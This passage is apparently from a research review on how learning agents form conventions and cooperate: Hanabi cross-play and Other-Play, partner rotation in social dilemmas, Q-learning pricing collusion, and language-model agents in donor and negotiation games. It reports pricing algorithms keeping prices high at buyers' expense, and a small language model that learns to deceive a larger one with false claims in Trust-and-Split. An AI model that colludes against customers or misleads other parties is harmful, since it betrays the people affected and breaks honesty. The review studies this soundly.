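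The figure of 2.52 overstates the effect of the seed alone, because each method's twelve agents came from four network designs with three seeds each, so many of the partners also differed in design. An agent from earlier work scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with partners that differed only in their seed. That comparison probably understates the seed's effect, because Hu and colleagues had picked this agent for its high cross-play score.

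### Removing the arbitrary choice

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, prevents agents from relying on choices that a stranger could just as well make differently. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they are paid only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1, and the tenth pays 0.9.

Agents in self-play settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1. With a partner from another run, they choose the same lever one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. In Other-Play, the training program secretly relabels the nine identical levers at random for each player in each episode, so a player who always pulls "lever 3" matches its partner only one time in nine during training as well. The 0.9 lever is the only one both players can still identify after the relabelling, so the agents learn to choose it and earn 0.9 with partners from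 other runs too.

A relabelling is a symmetry if it leaves the rules and rewards of the game unchanged. Self-play maximises J(π, π), the expected score when a policy π plays with a copy of itself. Other-Play instead maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over randomly drawn symmetries φ. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, assuming that nothing outside the rules distinguishes the symmetric options.

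The corridor shows a limit of this approach. If left and right are symmetric and there is no third option, the relabelled partner keeps left half of the time, so no policy can score above 0.5. Other-Play can avoid an arbitrary choice only if the game has an alternative that stands out.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues randomly swapped the five colours during training. They also tested an auxiliary task in which agents predict whether each card is playable, which encourages them to act on facts about the cards.

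| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play with almost no loss in self-play. It nearly eliminated incompatible strategies among the simplest networks, but more complex networks still developed them. Swapping colours also cannot remove conventions that treat all colours alike, such as one agent's use of a hint about any colour to mean that its partner should play the fifth card. The designer also has to know the game's symmetries in advance, although Hu and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could search for them.

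The gap is larger with three players. According to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play, when all three came from different runs. The paper's own method, off-belief learning, produced much smaller gaps. Its first-level agents use no conventions, and further levels raised self-play and cross-play scores at the same pace.

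Nearly all of these tests pair agents trained by one program with different seeds, whereas in practice a stranger's agent would come from another team's code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this matters for Other-Play in a newer cooperative game, Yokai. They used 22 versions of the training program, each with eight seeds, and varied the network type, learning-rate schedule, discount factor and similar details. After they discarded the 11 versions with low self-play scores, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, with overlapping confidence intervals.

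This result supports the standard test, but only for one method in one game. The same team produced all the versions, so the experiment does not cover the ways independent teams might misread a description of the method. It also does not cover ordinary self-play, which lacks Other-Play's protection against arbitrary choices.

Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to form several clusters, as one would expect if some pairs share a convention and others don't. Pairing every seed with every other does not make up for having few seeds, because one weak agent lowers many of the scores. To calculate their margins of error, Wolski and colleagues used each seed only once per comparison.

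They also cite a 2025 study by Forkel and colleagues, which showed that the strength of the entropy bonus can meaningfully change cross-play scores. The entropy bonus is the same reward for randomness that made two actor-critic learners less dependent on their starting preferences. So exploration may affect which convention the agents in a run adopt as well as whether they cooperate.

### Disagreement about what is fair

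In the corridor and in Hanabi, the players share a goal, so they have no conflict over which convention to use. The problem is harder when each convention favours a different player. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) studied agents that had learned to cooperate under different notions of fairness. Each agent punished violations of its own norm as defection, so agents cooperated well with partners who shared their norm but failed to cooperate with those who didn't.

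An unequal donation game shows how this can happen. Helping costs each player 1, but player A's help gives B 7, while B's help gives A only 3. One norm is to maximise the total payoff, so both always help. A then earns 2 per round and B earns 6. Another norm is to equalise payoffs. If B always helps and A helps every second round, both earn an average of 2.5 per round.

Suppose A was trained in a run that settled on equal payoffs, and B in a run that settled on the highest total. A skips a round, as its norm permits. B regards this as defection and stops helping. A then regards B as the defector and stops too, so both earn 0. Both would have earned more if they had shared either norm. They conflict here because each has learned the norm that favours it. If A had learned to maximise the total and B to equalise payoffs, there would have been no conflict, because A would have helped more often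 than B expected.

Stastny and colleagues proposed agents that can follow more than one norm, and found that these agents cooperated considerably more. But flexible agents are easier to exploit. If A always gives in to avoid punishment, B earns 6 by insisting on its norm and only 2.5 by compromising. If A never gives in, it risks earning nothing with a partner who is equally stubborn. Stastny and colleagues conclude that some failures will remain because of this trade-off.

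### Fixed pairs and changing partners

The agents in these tests met strangers only after training. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) instead changed the partners during training. They simulated 1,000 agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (R, S, T, P) = (3, 0, 5, 1). Each agent's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After each encounter, both agents shift these probabilities slightly in the direction that would have raised their own payoff against that partner.

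In one version, every agent kept the same partner. Over 100 runs, the average payoff fell close to 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and only a few pairs learned to cooperate. In the other version, the simulation paired the agents at random before every encounter. The average payoff again fell at first but then rose to 3, which means the whole population cooperated. The paper attributes this to "flexibility in partner choice", but the agents do not choose their partners.

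Cooperation emerges because the agents start with varied strategies. Most soon learn to defect, because few of their early partners reward cooperation. But some still reciprocate, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Once most of the population defects, these reciprocators gain by becoming more cooperative and more forgiving, and defectors who meet them gain by cooperating more. The final strategies forgive some defections, but not so many that agents gain by defecting. Evolving populations often go through similar stages, although the agents here don't copy one another.

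In the standard donation game, each extra act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 1. A tit-for-tat partner returns a benefit of 4, while a partner who always defects returns nothing. By a rough calculation, an agent that changes partners therefore gains on average from cooperating slightly more often if more than a quarter of its partners reciprocate. In a fixed pair of defectors, neither agent ever meets a reciprocator, so both keep learning to defect.

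Random pairing did not slow learning in large populations. McAvoy and colleagues found that the number of learning steps each agent needs to reach full cooperation stays finite even as the population grows without limit. Random partners also helped in a variant where the two players do best by taking turns defecting. Most fixed pairs ended up defecting, while medium-sized groups learned to cooperate and larger groups learned to take turns.

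### When does changing partners help?

In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) extended the comparison to populations of 50 agents in four games. These were the same prisoner's dilemma, a simplified version of Coins, a donation game where moderate help is better for the group than maximal help, and a dilemma in which repeated mutual defection degrades the environment. Agents earned higher average rewards with random partners than in fixed pairs in all four. In the environmental dilemma, fixed pairs learned to cooperate about two thirds of the time, while agents with random partners learned to cooperate fully. The advantage persisted when agents estimated the effect of each change from sampled play instead of calculating it exactly, though learning took longer.

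Merrill and McAvoy describe two earlier studies that found the opposite. In both, Q-learners with random partners ended up defecting, and they cooperated only when they had additional options, such as choosing partners or refusing to play. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that the learning algorithm, too little training or the use of one-shot games could explain the difference.

The one-shot games are probably the most important of these, because partners who meet for a single round cannot reward or punish each other. The "ephemeral" encounters of McAvoy and colleagues last 10,000 rounds on average, and are brief only in that each agent adjusts its strategy once before moving on. So these results don't show that strangers who meet for one round will learn to cooperate.

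The population also has to be large and varied enough to contain useful partners. In Merrill and McAvoy's prisoner's dilemma, populations of two to eight agents typically ended in defection, while cooperation became consistent with about ten or more. McAvoy and colleagues found no simple threshold, because the necessary size depends on the payoffs. If all agents start by always defecting, changing partners cannot help, because no agent ever meets one worth cooperating with.

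More variety is not always better, however. Merrill and McAvoy varied how extreme the initial strategies were, from probabilities mostly near 0 or 1 to more moderate ones. Agents that stored their strategies in tables learned to cooperate across much of this range, but the most extreme setting gave the lowest rewards. Neural networks were more sensitive to the initial strategies, and reliably learned to cooperate from fairly extreme ones but often failed when every probability was equally likely at the start. Small changes to a network's weights can change its behaviour a lot, so a population of networks may lose its initial variety early in training.

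Merrill and McAvoy blame the poor result at the most extreme setting partly on the payoff of 0 for cooperating alone, which they say gives agents no signal to learn from. That can't be right as stated, because adding 1 to every payoff would turn the 0 into a 1 without changing which adjustments raise an agent's payoff, or by how much. A likelier reason, which they also mention, is that very extreme strategies are hard to change through learning.

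Changing partners can also do harm if a good outcome requires the players to take different roles. McAvoy and colleagues tested a repeated game in which each player either insists on its own preference or yields. If one insists and the other yields, they earn 3 and 2 respectively. If both insist, they earn 1 each, and if both yield, they earn nothing. Fixed pairs quickly divided the roles and came close to the best possible average of 2.5. Populations with random partners did much worse, because agents that have learned to insist often meet each other. If each agent always insisted or always yielded, the average payoff with random partners could not exceed about 1.56, whatever the proportion of each.

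In stag hunts, random partners led to the best outcome if the average of S and T was greater than P. Neither of the standard stag hunts meets this condition, so these results give no reason to expect that changing partners would lead to cooperation in the risky one.

Training in a group does not make agents compatible with outsiders either. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four Hanabi agents, with each agent playing with all the others in its population. Agents scored about 23.5 within their own population and about 20 with members of the other. Each population had developed its own colour hints, and the cross-play score would have been lower if the agents had used them more often.

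## Is collusion between pricing algorithms stable cooperation or a failure to explore?

Collusion between pricing algorithms is partly stable cooperation and partly a failure to explore, at least for the Q-learners that researchers have studied most. A trained seller that cuts its price once usually loses more from its rival's reaction than it gains. But a seller that searched fully would nearly always find a more elaborate way to undercut its rival at a profit.

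Sellers that keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. The standard market in this research has two sellers with similar products that cost 1 to make. When each charges its best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per round. When they maximise their joint profit, both charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338. A seller that charges 1.47 while its rival charges 1.93 earns 0.368, and the rival earns 0.118. This is a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means charging the high price. Mutual cooperation raises the sellers' profits by 51% and the price by 31%, so a training method that produced cooperation on every seed would be the worst one for buyers.

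Economists usually call high prices collusion only if sellers sustain them by rewarding and punishing each other. Accidental high prices harm buyers just as much while they last, but they could disappear once firms use algorithms that explore better.

### The founding experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learners set prices in this market. Each chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, based on both sellers' prices in the last round. With 225 possible pairs of last-round prices, each seller had 3,375 estimates to learn. The discount factor was 0.95, and the initial estimates were the average payoffs against a rival that prices at random.

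The exploration rate started at 1 and decayed as exp(−βt), where t is the number of rounds. With β = 0.000004, the value used in the most detailed tests, sellers still chose prices at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of β and the learning rate, with 1,000 runs for each. A run ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

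They measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the joint maximum. Its average was between 70% and 90% at every combination. In the detailed setting it was 85%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between runs. The seed therefore had little influence on whether prices ended up high, but it did affect the pattern:

- In 28% of runs, both sellers charged the same constant price.
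- In 37%, they charged different constant prices.
- In 24%, they alternated between two pairs of prices.
- In 12%, they went through a longer cycle.

Sellers priced almost competitively when collusion could not be profitable. Sellers without memory had only modest profit gains. With a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was 16%, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price would alone produce about 12%. When collusion could be profitable, the gain fell as the number of sellers rose, but it was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

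To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies. The other seller cut its price in response, for example to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first lost more during this price war than it had gained from its initial cut.

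The sellers never learned grim trigger, and Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the strategy's fragility under exploration. The learned strategies return to cooperation after a punishment, as win-stay lose-shift does.

### High prices without punishment

Other experiments produced high prices that punishment could not explain. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared two updating rules. Under asynchronous updating, as in ordinary Q-learning, a seller learns only about the price it charged. Under synchronous updating, it also works out what every other price would have earned. Sellers could end up close to the monopoly price with asynchronous updating and at competitive prices with synchronous updating.

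These sellers offered identical products, so buyers went to the cheaper one. Some sellers had no memory, and others cared only about the current round, so neither kind had any reason to fear retaliation. They started with very high estimates of what each price would earn, and lowered the estimate for a price as they tried it. Suppose a seller tries a price of 1.3 several times while its rival charges 1.2. It sells nothing, so its estimate for 1.3 falls. If the rival later charges 1.8, a price of 1.3 would be very profitable, but the seller may never try it again. A synchronous seller would notice, because it keeps recalculating what 1.3 would earn.

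Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion about a different market. Their algorithms used batteries to buy and sell stored electricity, and observed only past market prices and their own payoffs. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin argue could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. A follow-up by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), *Collusion by mistake*, adds evidence that more sophisticated algorithms might compete more.

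Replying in *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accepted that such "spurious" collusion exists but attributed it to the high starting estimates. They simulated the market with identical products, running each setting 1,000 times. Sellers without memory again charged high prices if optimistic estimates were their only reason to explore, but almost always charged the lowest price above cost if they explored at random instead. Sellers with memory that explored at random also priced competitively when impatient, but earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit when patient enough. Only these patient sellers punished forced price cuts.

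This reply answers the objection about sellers that cannot punish, and it fits the one-shot pseudo-equilibrium described earlier, which disappears with enough exploration. But it doesn't show that patient sellers with memory have found an equilibrium. The theoretical paper *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners that could punish price cuts still charge the collusive price in every situation, without rewarding or punishing anyone.

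### Two prices instead of fifteen

With 15 prices, there are too many pairs of strategies to list. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) therefore reduces the market to two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, which leaves 256 pairs. The only equilibria are those in which both sellers always defect, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay lose-shift.

They ran this version 1,000 times with a discount factor of 0.95, letting exploration decay faster than in the original because there was less to learn.

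| Where the pair ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 41% |
| Grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Always defect | 3.6% |
| Other pairs of strategies, not equilibria | 53% |

Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of these high prices must have come from pairs that had not reached a collusive equilibrium.

Win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger emerged in 55% of runs when exploration faded 100 times more slowly, but in only 1% when it faded 100 times faster. This is evidence that not all collusion comes from exploring too little. Sellers need extensive early exploration to learn punishments, but exploration must then fade, because win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium in this market only when the exploration rate is below 0.29. So, as in the donation game, a fall in cooperation under heavier permanent exploration doesn't show that the cooperation was accidental.

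den Boer and colleagues also showed that the forced price cut is not a reliable test of collusion. Suppose both sellers charge the high price and seller A makes a forced cut. Seller B responds with a low price, A also charges the low price, and then both return to the high one. A loses by this, so it looks as if punishment were sustaining cooperation. But in their example, A does not respond when B cuts its price. B could undercut A in every round and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338.

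Den Boer and colleagues' other main objection is that the sellers settle too late for their later profits to matter much. At a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after round 165 together make up less than 0.1% of total discounted profit, while the original sellers needed at least 400,000 rounds to settle. In the first 165 rounds, the sellers choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive one. When den Boer and colleagues centred the price range on the competitive price, random pricing earned over a fifth less than the competitive profit.

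This weakens the claim that a firm with that discount factor would profit from adopting the algorithm. A firm that changes prices daily would have a discount factor much closer to 1, so later profits would matter more. But in the two-price market, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1. Calvano and colleagues point out that sellers begin to raise prices well before their strategies settle, and that firms could train them in simulation first. Training in simulation works only if what a seller learns with one rival is useful with another.

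Firms may also not want to use Q-learning at all. den Boer and colleagues let a Q-learner compete with Exp3, a standard algorithm that scores each price by its past earnings and chooses higher-scoring prices more often. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each achieved 49% of the possible profit gain. A firm that switched to Exp3 got 62% and left its rival with 26%. If both switched, each got 37%. By these figures, the choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma, with Q-learning as the cooperative move. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence Q-learning is especially common in actual pricing software.

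### Would a full search find a profitable deviation?

The best way to distinguish stable cooperation from a failure to explore is to freeze each seller's learned strategy in turn and calculate the other's most profitable response. High prices are an equilibrium if neither seller could earn more by changing its strategy. Otherwise, at least one seller has failed to find a more profitable strategy, even if its rival punishes simple price cuts.

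Cutting the price once and then returning to the learned strategy is only one of many possible deviations. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round. One undercuts the other and earns 13, and the rival responds with a low price for one round. In that round, the first seller follows its learned strategy, charges far too little and earns 4. Its total over the two rounds is 17 instead of 20, so the cut seems unprofitable. But if a better price would earn it 8 in the second round, and the rival would still return to the high price afterwards, it would make 21 and could repeat the plan every two rounds.

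Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners with 15 prices for two million rounds, with occasional restarts from random prices, and calculated the best response exactly. They also trained five pairs under the original stopping rule.

| | Calvano and colleagues | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, main set | Five pairs, original stopping rule |
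|---|---|---|---|
| A single price cut does not pay | Over 95% of cases | 92% of pairs | 5 of 5 pairs |
| Reported profit lost by not deviating | 0.2% | 17.5% | 10.4% |
| Both sellers at a best response | About half of runs | 1 of 1,024 pairs | – |

The studies' results match for single price cuts but differ on equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues also compared each seller's strategy with the best response, and concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit their algorithms. The gap between 0.2% and 10.4% seems too large for chance, even with only five pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation covered only a change in one move, after which the seller follows its learned strategy. That would explain the gap. The original description is ambiguous, since it refers to best responses but also to a system of linear equations, which would fit the simpler calculation.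 Running both calculations on the same trained sellers would show whether the difference in method accounts for the gap.

If the larger figures are right, sellers in this market deter simple price cuts, but high prices persist because no seller tries the better plans. We can't tell from the calculation how quickly cooperation would break down if a seller tried one, because it assumes that the rival keeps its strategy, and a rival that was still learning might adapt.

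Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go further and argue that the sellers have no punishment mechanism. In 89% of pairs, prices return to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so they must also return to it after a price cut. A forced price increase also leads to a price war, as Epivent and Lambin had found.

But neither result rules out punishment. Two win-stay lose-shift players also return to mutual cooperation from every situation, and deter defection when they are patient enough. Calvano and colleagues had noted in their reply that grim trigger also punishes price increases, though they found it puzzling that their sellers had learned to do so. Profitable deviations are much stronger evidence against stable collusion.

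The number of available prices also matters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 200 without training for longer, the average price fell from 64% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 23%, and the differences between seeds almost disappeared. Collusion weakened because each seller had less experience of each situation. Too little exploration can therefore also reduce prices, which fits the results with two prices.

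### Sellers trained separately

Collusion mostly fails when sellers from different runs meet. In the original experiment, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% when Calvano and colleagues re-matched trained sellers. The sellers could still learn but no longer explored at random, and they recovered much of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped all learning before re-matching their sellers. Average prices had been 67% of the way to the monopoly price, and they fell to 13%. The drop was just as large when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. These sellers had learned to charge the same price but reacted differently when prices changed, much like the win-stay lose-shift and grim-trigger players from different runs.

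Eschenbaum and colleagues, whose work Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise, found that high prices can survive re-matching if each seller remembers only its own last price. Such a seller cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so punishment cannot keep these prices high once learning stops. Cooperation that works with any partner may therefore be easier to exploit than cooperation that depends on a particular one.

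Language-model sellers can also explain their prices in words. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who placed language models in a market much like the original one. They examined whether the models reasoned about the risk of price wars and whether the models responded to rivals' past prices in a way consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. The 2026 paper applies similar analyses to its own agents.

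Concern about a price war in a language model's output may explain why the model keeps its price high, but its rival might never start one. Testing this would again require searching for a profitable deviation against the rival's actual behaviour. The search is much harder than with Q-learners, because a language model can respond to the whole price history and to the wording of its instructions, while the Q-learners respond only to 225 combinations of last-round prices.

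## Do groups of language-model agents also end up in different regimes?

Groups of language-model agents can end up in different regimes even when only the random draws differ. But all copies of a model start with the same behaviour from pretraining, so the choice of model and the wording of its instructions often matter more than the seed. When researchers train language models further on the rewards of a prisoner's dilemma, ordinary methods lead to defection on nearly every seed.

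A group of language-model agents can change its behaviour while the models' weights stay fixed, because each agent acts differently when its text prompt changes. The prompt contains the rules, the agent's past experience and sometimes the strategies of successful agents. The model draws each word at random from the probabilities it has calculated. A different word early on can change an agent's strategy, and other agents then react to that strategy or copy it.

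Reinforcement learning instead changes the weights after each batch of games, so the same random draws also determine what goes into each update, as they did with the smaller networks described earlier.

### A donor game played over generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, kept the weights fixed and let strategies spread through text. Twelve copies of one model each start with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair can give up any share of its units, with the other receiving twice that amount. No two agents meet again, so a donor can benefit only if later donors see its record and reward it (indirect reciprocity). A donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given one round earlier, and so on for up to three rounds.

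Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before it plays. The six richest agents survive, and six new agents write their own strategies after reading those of the survivors. This continues for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran five such societies for each of three models:

- With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three societies became cooperative and two did not.
- With Gemini 1.5 Flash, results also varied, and several societies improved before cooperation crashed.
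- With GPT-4o, resources declined over the generations in all five societies.

The Claude societies already differed in the first generation. In the three that became cooperative, agents initially gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average. In the other two, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society starting below some threshold is bound to end in defection, much like a population starting outside the cooperative basin of attraction.

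This is weak evidence for a threshold, because even if first-generation donations had no effect, the three successful societies would have the three highest averages one time in ten. Larger societies would test this better. The five averages have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, which would fall to about 1.3 points in societies of 120 agents if agents choose their strategies independently. Most of these societies should then end in the same regime, unless the threshold is very close to their average.

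Small differences in generosity also produce large differences in final resources, the study's main measure, because gifts multiply in this game. If everyone always gives 44%, the agents finish with 238 units on average, and if everyone gives 54%, they finish with 554. Comparing societies by final resources therefore exaggerates the differences in their behaviour.

### Selection or biased rewriting?

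Cooperation could spread among the Claude agents because generous agents become richer and survive, or because new agents tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they read. If new agents gave 5 percentage points more than the survivors, and survival didn't depend on generosity, the average gift would still rise by 2.5 points per generation, because half of the agents are new in each generation. Over the whole experiment, it would rise by 22.5 points.

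Vallinder and Hughes see signs of both. In the best Claude run, more generous agents tended to survive in six of the ten generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Six out of ten could easily be chance, and Vallinder and Hughes call the effect weak. They also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, but they did not test this bias separately. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting by adding a condition without selection, so any steady change there must come from the rewriting.

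The bias is an example of the unequal mutation that García and Traulsen studied, and it could be very strong here. Half of the agents write new strategies in each generation, whereas cooperation in Tkadlec and colleagues' model peaked at mutation rates of a few percent. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a language model modifies successful strategies instead of drawing new ones at random.

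The strategies became more elaborate over the generations, especially with Claude, and Vallinder and Hughes take this as a sign that strategic considerations drive cooperation. But some of the added rules had no effect. For example, one Claude strategy from the tenth generation called for larger gifts in the last 14% of rounds, even though agents did not know how many rounds there would be. As with language models that set prices, what an agent writes is not enough to establish what sustains its cooperation.

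Changing the information that agents receive provides better evidence. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation rose less among Claude agents and no longer rose among Gemini agents. With so little information, a donor can't tell whether a recipient gave little out of greed or to punish a greedy partner.

In another version, donors could also spend some of their own units to destroy some of the recipient's. More of the Claude societies improved, although agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a handful of cases across five runs. The possibility of punishment may have changed the strategies they wrote, but with so few runs the improvement could also be due to chance. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

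### Conventions and committed minorities

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a game with no temptation to defect. Twenty-four copies of a model meet in random pairs, and each picks one of ten letters. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters but does not mention a larger group.

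Populations of all four models tested came to agree on a single letter, although the rules didn't reward agreement across the whole group. Three models took about 15 rounds, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won far more often than others. Separately trained robots in a corridor also settled on arbitrary conventions, but they were equally likely to settle on either side.

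A preference for certain letters could explain this, so Ashery and colleagues tested agents with no memory. Some models preferred certain letters from the start. But when Llama 3.1 chose between only Q and M, it picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The average share of M choices was still close to half after one encounter but rose to 56.3% after two, and the populations then tended to settle on M.

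The bias lies in how agents respond to what they remember. Agents that had failed to match twice, playing a different letter each time, next chose their latest partner's letter in 85% of cases when it was M but in only 45% when it was Q. Agents that had chosen the two letters equally often therefore drifted towards M, and each success with M made the next one more likely.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can have a bias that its members lack. This is true if one tests the members only before they have any experience. But in the experiments, single agents with particular memories responded unevenly, so a more thorough test of isolated agents would also have revealed the bias, which interaction then amplifies.

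Once a population had settled, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker convention without any such agents. According to the paper, the critical share was between 10% and 40% in earlier theoretical models and 25% in an experiment with people.

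These figures reflect more than differences between models. The 2% figure represents a single agent in Llama 3 populations of 48. Those agents also had a memory of only three encounters instead of five, which probably made their choices easier to change. For the other models, the critical share was the smallest that overturned the convention within 30 rounds, and smaller groups might have succeeded with more time.

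Stochastic stability helps explain why one convention is much harder to overturn. Both letters give the same payoff, so equal error rates would favour neither. But agents deviate more often from the weaker convention than from the stronger one. Bergin and Lipman showed that such a difference in error rates can determine which convention a population follows most of the time. Here, the difference comes from the models' training rather than the payoffs.

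### Training language models on social dilemmas

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small Gemma 2 models with PPO. Each model saw the rules and the last round's moves and answered with a single letter. In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs (R, S, T, P) = (3, 0, 4, 1), all five seeds ended in mutual defection, even though cooperation can earn more against some opponents. Over a 20-round game against a grim-trigger player, always cooperating earns 60, while always defecting earns 23.

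The pairs also defected on all ten seeds of a version where one player received 6 for mutual cooperation. That player no longer had a reason to defect against a cooperator, but its partner still had one.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained the models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares the reward from each game with the average reward from similar games. They labelled the actions in the prisoner's dilemma A and B so that the models would not simply recognise the game. All the models at first received higher rewards than mutual defection would have given them, then drifted down to that level.

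Piche and colleagues also tested a game with messages, Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Players earn the most over time, an average of 50 each per round, if they honestly reveal who values the coins more and let that player take them all. If both always claim every coin, they average 27.5 each. Models trained with GRPO told the truth about how much they valued the coins but claimed all of them anyway.

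The table lists results for which the number of seeds is clear. The first four rows come from Garcia Segura and colleagues and the last two from Piche and colleagues. In the equilibria of chicken, one player goes straight and gets 3 while the other swerves and gets 1.

| Game | Training method | Seeds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | PPO | 5 | All defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one player prefers mutual cooperation | PPO | 10 | All defect |
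| Stag hunt | PPO | 10 | 9 hunt hare, 1 hunts stag |
| Chicken | PPO | 10 | 5 favour each player |
| Trust-and-Split | GRPO | 8 | All greedy |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | 8 | 6 cooperate, 2 greedy |

Advantage Alignment, used in the last row, takes the partner's interests into account by reinforcing moves that help the partner if the agent has recently done well and discouraging those moves if it has done badly. The eight runs averaged 41.6 per round, but probably none earned close to that. If the two greedy runs earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46.

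However, the two greedy runs may not represent a second equilibrium. In the unsuccessful runs, the probabilities that the software used to generate text eventually stopped matching those it used for training. The updates became unreliable, and the models stopped following the required answer format. Piche and colleagues don't establish whether this caused the greedy behaviour or followed it. When they applied the method to another model, Olmo 3, it ended up producing malformed text with all three seeds. A low score in such experiments can therefore result from failed training rather than from agents learning to defect.

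### Why a cooperative start is not enough

Language models often cooperate before any training on the game, but cooperation survives reinforcement learning only if agents also respond to defection. Pretraining therefore does not necessarily place them in the cooperative basin.

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma used by Piche and colleagues, with payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1), and both cooperate 90% of the time. Defecting once earns an agent 1.9 more on average in that round. The partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 3.1 to the agent, or 2.8 at the discount factor of 0.9. Counting only that next round, defection is no longer worthwhile if it lowers the partner's chance of cooperating by about 68 percentage points. A partner that forgives most defections therefore teaches the agent to defect. Cooperating indiscriminately also makes defection more tempting, since a single defection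 would earn only 1.1 more if the partner cooperated 10% of the time.

Another experiment by Piche and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a small model in Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. The small model learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock to make its own coins seem more valuable, and the larger model accepted such claims.

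Language models can also adapt to a partner during a game, which Weis and colleagues consider important for cooperation. Their own, much smaller agents came to cooperate when they played varied partners, but not if they were told each partner's strategy at the start instead of having to infer it from the partner's moves. Piche and colleagues added limited variety by having the agent play half its games against earlier versions of itself. Without Advantage Alignment, the agent still became greedy with all three random seeds.

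### When the label matters more than the seed

Pretraining also changes how the seed can affect the outcome. Both studies trained a small set of added weights, which normally don't change a model's answers until training begins. Runs with different seeds therefore start with the same behaviour, and only chance during training can lead them to different regimes. This is most likely if their shared starting point lies near the edge of a basin.

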